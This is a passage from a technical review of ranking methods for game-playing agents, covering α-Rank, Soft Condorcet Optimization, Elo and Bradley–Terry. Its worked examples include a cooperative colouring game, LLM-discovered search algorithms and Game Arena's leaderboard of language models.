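Koliou and Vouros applied α-Rank to a cooperative graph-colouring game. Two players move simultaneously to colour ten blocks on a grid, aiming to give neighbouring blocks different colours. Some blocks start hidden and appear at random. A player earns 1 point for each neighbouring block with a different colour and loses 2 for each with the same colour. A player who tries to colour a hidden or already coloured block loses 10 points, and if both players choose the same block, each loses 1.

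The researchers trained programs with eleven styles of play, which differ in whether they prefer warm or cool colours, blocks with many or few neighbours, and many or few different colours. Each program trained alone, so the game tests how well styles learned independently work together. The researchers then simulated each of the 121 pairings 5,000 times and left the style preferences out of the payoffs.

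At α = 2, the top profile, with a score of 0.42, pairs a first player that prefers warm colours and blocks with few neighbours with a second that prefers cool colours and blocks with many. At α = 10, its score was 1. This makes sense because the two players rarely go for the same block or colour. No other pairing in the table has a higher combined payoff.

The profile that α-Rank ranks first is a pure Nash equilibrium of Koliou and Vouros's payoff table. They name a different profile as the equilibrium, but in that profile one player could raise its payoff from 3.15 to 3.22 by switching styles. Their example therefore does not show that α-Rank and Nash equilibrium disagree.

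The scores are sensitive to small payoff differences. Both players choose from the same styles, so swapping their roles should make little difference, but the swapped version of the top profile is not in the top six. In the original version, the warm player earns 3.17 and would earn at most 3.16 with any other style. In the swapped version, the same style earns 3.15 and three other styles earn 3.16. If the two roles are interchangeable, the profiles are equally good and a sampling error of about 0.02 explains their difference in rank.

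The top-ranked profile also depends on the grid layout. Two other layouts each gave a different top profile, and averaging the payoff tables of all three layouts gave a fourth. In each layout's top profile, one player preferred warm colours and the other preferred cool ones. This pattern is a safer conclusion than the rank of any single pairing.

### Comparing search algorithms across hundreds of games

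Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used α-Rank as one part of a larger ranking method in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. In their system, a language model repeatedly edits the code of a search algorithm, which simulates possible continuations of a game, and the system keeps the versions that play well across 50 training games. The researchers then compared the resulting algorithms with 15 established ones, giving each 50 milliseconds per move.

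The algorithms were first played against one another in each game and ranked with α-Rank. α-Rank was chosen over Elo because Elo can't represent cycles. Nash equilibrium was also rejected for games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum.

The second stage combines the games. A point in one game is not worth the same as a point in another, so the researchers treat each game's α-Rank order as a ballot and combine the ballots with Soft Condorcet Optimization, the most accurate method on Atari in the previous section's comparison. It gives each algorithm a rating θ. For every ballot that places a above b, it adds a penalty of

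1 / (1 + e^((θₐ − θ_b)/τ)),

where τ sets how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is near 0 if a's rating is well above b's and near 1 if it is well below, so the total roughly counts the pairs that the ratings put in the wrong order. The method adjusts the ratings step by step to lower the total.

Soft Condorcet Optimization and Elo can rank the same algorithms differently. Suppose three games rank the algorithms A, B, C and two games rank them B, C, A. A is ahead of B in three of the five games and ahead of C in three of the five, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the candidate that beats each of the others by a majority. But B has seven pairwise wins in total, A has six and C has two, so Elo puts B first. Soft Condorcet Optimization puts A first, because the order A, B, C conflicts with the games' rankings on four pairs and B, A, C conflicts on five. Lanctot and colleagues note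 that the best ratings under this method always put a Condorcet winner first if there is one. An evaluator who wants to avoid bad results might prefer B, since A comes last in two of the five games.

Li and colleagues ran their discovery system five times. The table compares the average result with PUCT, the search rule used in AlphaZero:

| Test games | Discovered algorithms' rating | PUCT's rating | Games in which the discovered algorithm ranks above PUCT |
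|---|---|---|---|
| 50 training games | 509.3 | 503.9 | 65% |
| 19 new games | 509.4 | 503.2 | 62% |
| 360 computer-generated games | 509.0 | 499.4 | 70% |
| 17 games with neural networks | 508.9 | 508.1 | 53% |

The discovered algorithms have the highest average rating in all four groups. Ratings can range from 0 to 1,000, but the method puts nearly all of them close to 500, so the percentages are easier to interpret. In the last group the percentage has a standard error of 8 points, so the discovered algorithms and PUCT are about equal. Turning α-Rank scores into ballots also discards their sizes, so a score of 0.39 against 0.22 counts the same as 1 against 0.

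The same researchers also measured exploitability, the amount that opponents could gain by playing a best response, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In Leduc poker, the discovered search algorithm was less exploitable with 100 simulations per move than PUCT was with 1,000. But a discovered component that guesses the hidden cards from opponents' actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21, probably because a worst-case opponent can mislead it. α-Rank could not have measured this because it uses only results against the opponents in the table. For the same reason, a high rank among these 16 algorithms is weak evidence of how well an algorithm would play against stronger outsiders. In the researchers' tests, specialized engines at medium and high difficulty won nearly every game against the discovered algorithms.

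### Why a large leaderboard still uses an Elo-type model

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, run Game Arena, where language models play games against one another. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena's November leaderboard of 39 models, based on 147,015 matches in ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a word game for teams. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356.

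The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which each language model i has a strength γᵢ and beats j with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). Setting the rating to 400 log₁₀ γᵢ gives the Elo formula, so the leaderboard also can't represent cycles. Gemini 4 Carbon's 63-point lead corresponds to a 59% chance of beating the runner-up. The leaderboard weights each match in inverse proportion to the number of matches in its game, so the 29,932 poker matches have the same total weight as the 8,838 chess matches.

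The people who built the leaderboard know the alternatives well. Marc Lanctot, for example, co-wrote the Game Arena paper, the original α-Rank paper, and Li and colleagues' study. Plomecka and colleagues give practical reasons for their choice of method. They need to combine games with incompatible scores, keep frequently played games from dominating, and add new models without replaying the whole tournament.

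Rating each model with a single strength also reduces the number of matches needed. If A clearly beats B and B clearly beats C, the ratings already predict with confidence how A would do against C. Game Arena's scheduler fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each game and schedules fewer matches between two models once there is more than 95% confidence about which is stronger. It used 62% fewer matches than a fixed schedule and cut the cost from $3.81 million to $1.44 million. α-Rank can't save matches this way without extra assumptions, because the results of A against B and B against C don't determine the arrow between A and C.

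To test the scheduler, Plomecka and colleagues replayed a complete chess tournament of 18 models and 6,120 games. The scheduler needed 1,462 games on average, put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, and found the same top five in all 200 replays. But the researchers also ranked the full tournament with a Bradley–Terry model, so the test shows that the scheduler can reproduce that ranking with fewer games, but not whether the results contain cycles that the ranking leaves out.

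Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that a single strength rating may not describe a model across all ten games, and in their data it often doesn't. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal ratings in the first release (247 and 243). But Opus won 54 of their 68 matches in four board games, while Sol won all eight of their chess matches and 118 of their 200 poker matches.

This poor fit makes the ratings depend on which matches the scheduler chooses. In a simulation that removed each model and rated it again as if it were new, the top three models ended up 61 to 71 points below their original ratings, a drop about as large as the leader's advantage. The simulated scheduler stopped lopsided matches sooner than the real one had, so the new ratings relied more on close matches and moved towards the middle. Sampling noise does not explain the drop. If the Bradley–Terry model fitted every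 matchup, the choice of matches would affect only the precision of the ratings.

The models' order is more robust than their scores. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the games, including average win rates and average ranks. Each reversed the order of between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models, and five of the six kept the same four models on top. None used α-Rank or a Nash equilibrium, so it is unclear how much those methods would change the leaderboard.

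### What a noisy comparison rewards

Lanctot and colleagues' comparison of 17 methods, discussed in the previous section, supports using Elo in practice. They concluded that Elo is consistently reliable despite its known flaws.

Nash averaging gives more weight to hard tasks, which could distort a ranking of the Atari agents because their order varies between games. In 15 of the 57 games, the order of the eight agents differed from the consensus on at least 8 of the 28 pairs.

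The results suggest that the choice of opponent matters more than whether a method uses an equilibrium. Maximal lotteries, the voting method described earlier, also solve a zero-sum game, but both players choose agents and the tasks act as voters. On the artificial data, maximal lotteries had an average error of 0.019, compared with 0.124 for Nash averaging. On Atari, the versions of the two methods that update after every score had errors of 0.135 and 0.241, respectively.

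When the researchers made the rankings from the artificial tasks differ more, sampling a small set of tasks chosen to represent the range of rankings gave the lowest error, 0.037, compared with 0.050 for Elo and 0.285 for Nash averaging. Task selection therefore deserves at least as much attention as the rating formula.

However, the comparison tested only how well each method recovers a single order from first to last. The researchers generated each artificial task's ranking as a noisy copy of one true order, and their Atari benchmark was also a single consensus order. A method that correctly reported a cycle would gain nothing for it, so these results do not show how well Elo works when the evaluator needs to know about cycles.

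### Testing a ranking as a forecast

α-Rank's scores are supposed to describe how long strategies persist. A direct test would let a population of agents learn from or copy one another, record how common each strategy was, and compare those shares with the scores. None of these studies does this. They compute rankings from results that others had already collected or from matches between fixed agents, and then check whether the rankings look sensible, agree with another method or stay stable.

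The chess snapshots come closest to α-Rank's model because they record a real learning process over time. But AlphaZero improved by changing its network, whereas individuals in the model copy existing strategies. A score computed halfway through training can show which existing snapshot is hardest to displace, but it can't be used to predict later snapshots.

Game Arena's population also changed, growing from 23 models to 39 between the first release and November. Only 2 of the 105 pairs among the 15 unchanged models switched order in that time, which is evidence that the ratings are stable. But which models stayed in the competition did not depend on their ratings. As newer models arrived in October, the organizers stopped scheduling six models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is 12th of 39, while GPT-6 Luna, in last place, kept playing. Forecasting which models remain in use would require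 modeling release dates and prices as well as match results.

Researchers could design a better test by following the experiments of Cason and colleagues, which compared people's average play with both the Nash equilibrium and a prediction from learning theory. They could make the same comparison for programs and add α-Rank's scores. For the test to be fair, they would have to choose α and the copying rule before seeing the results.
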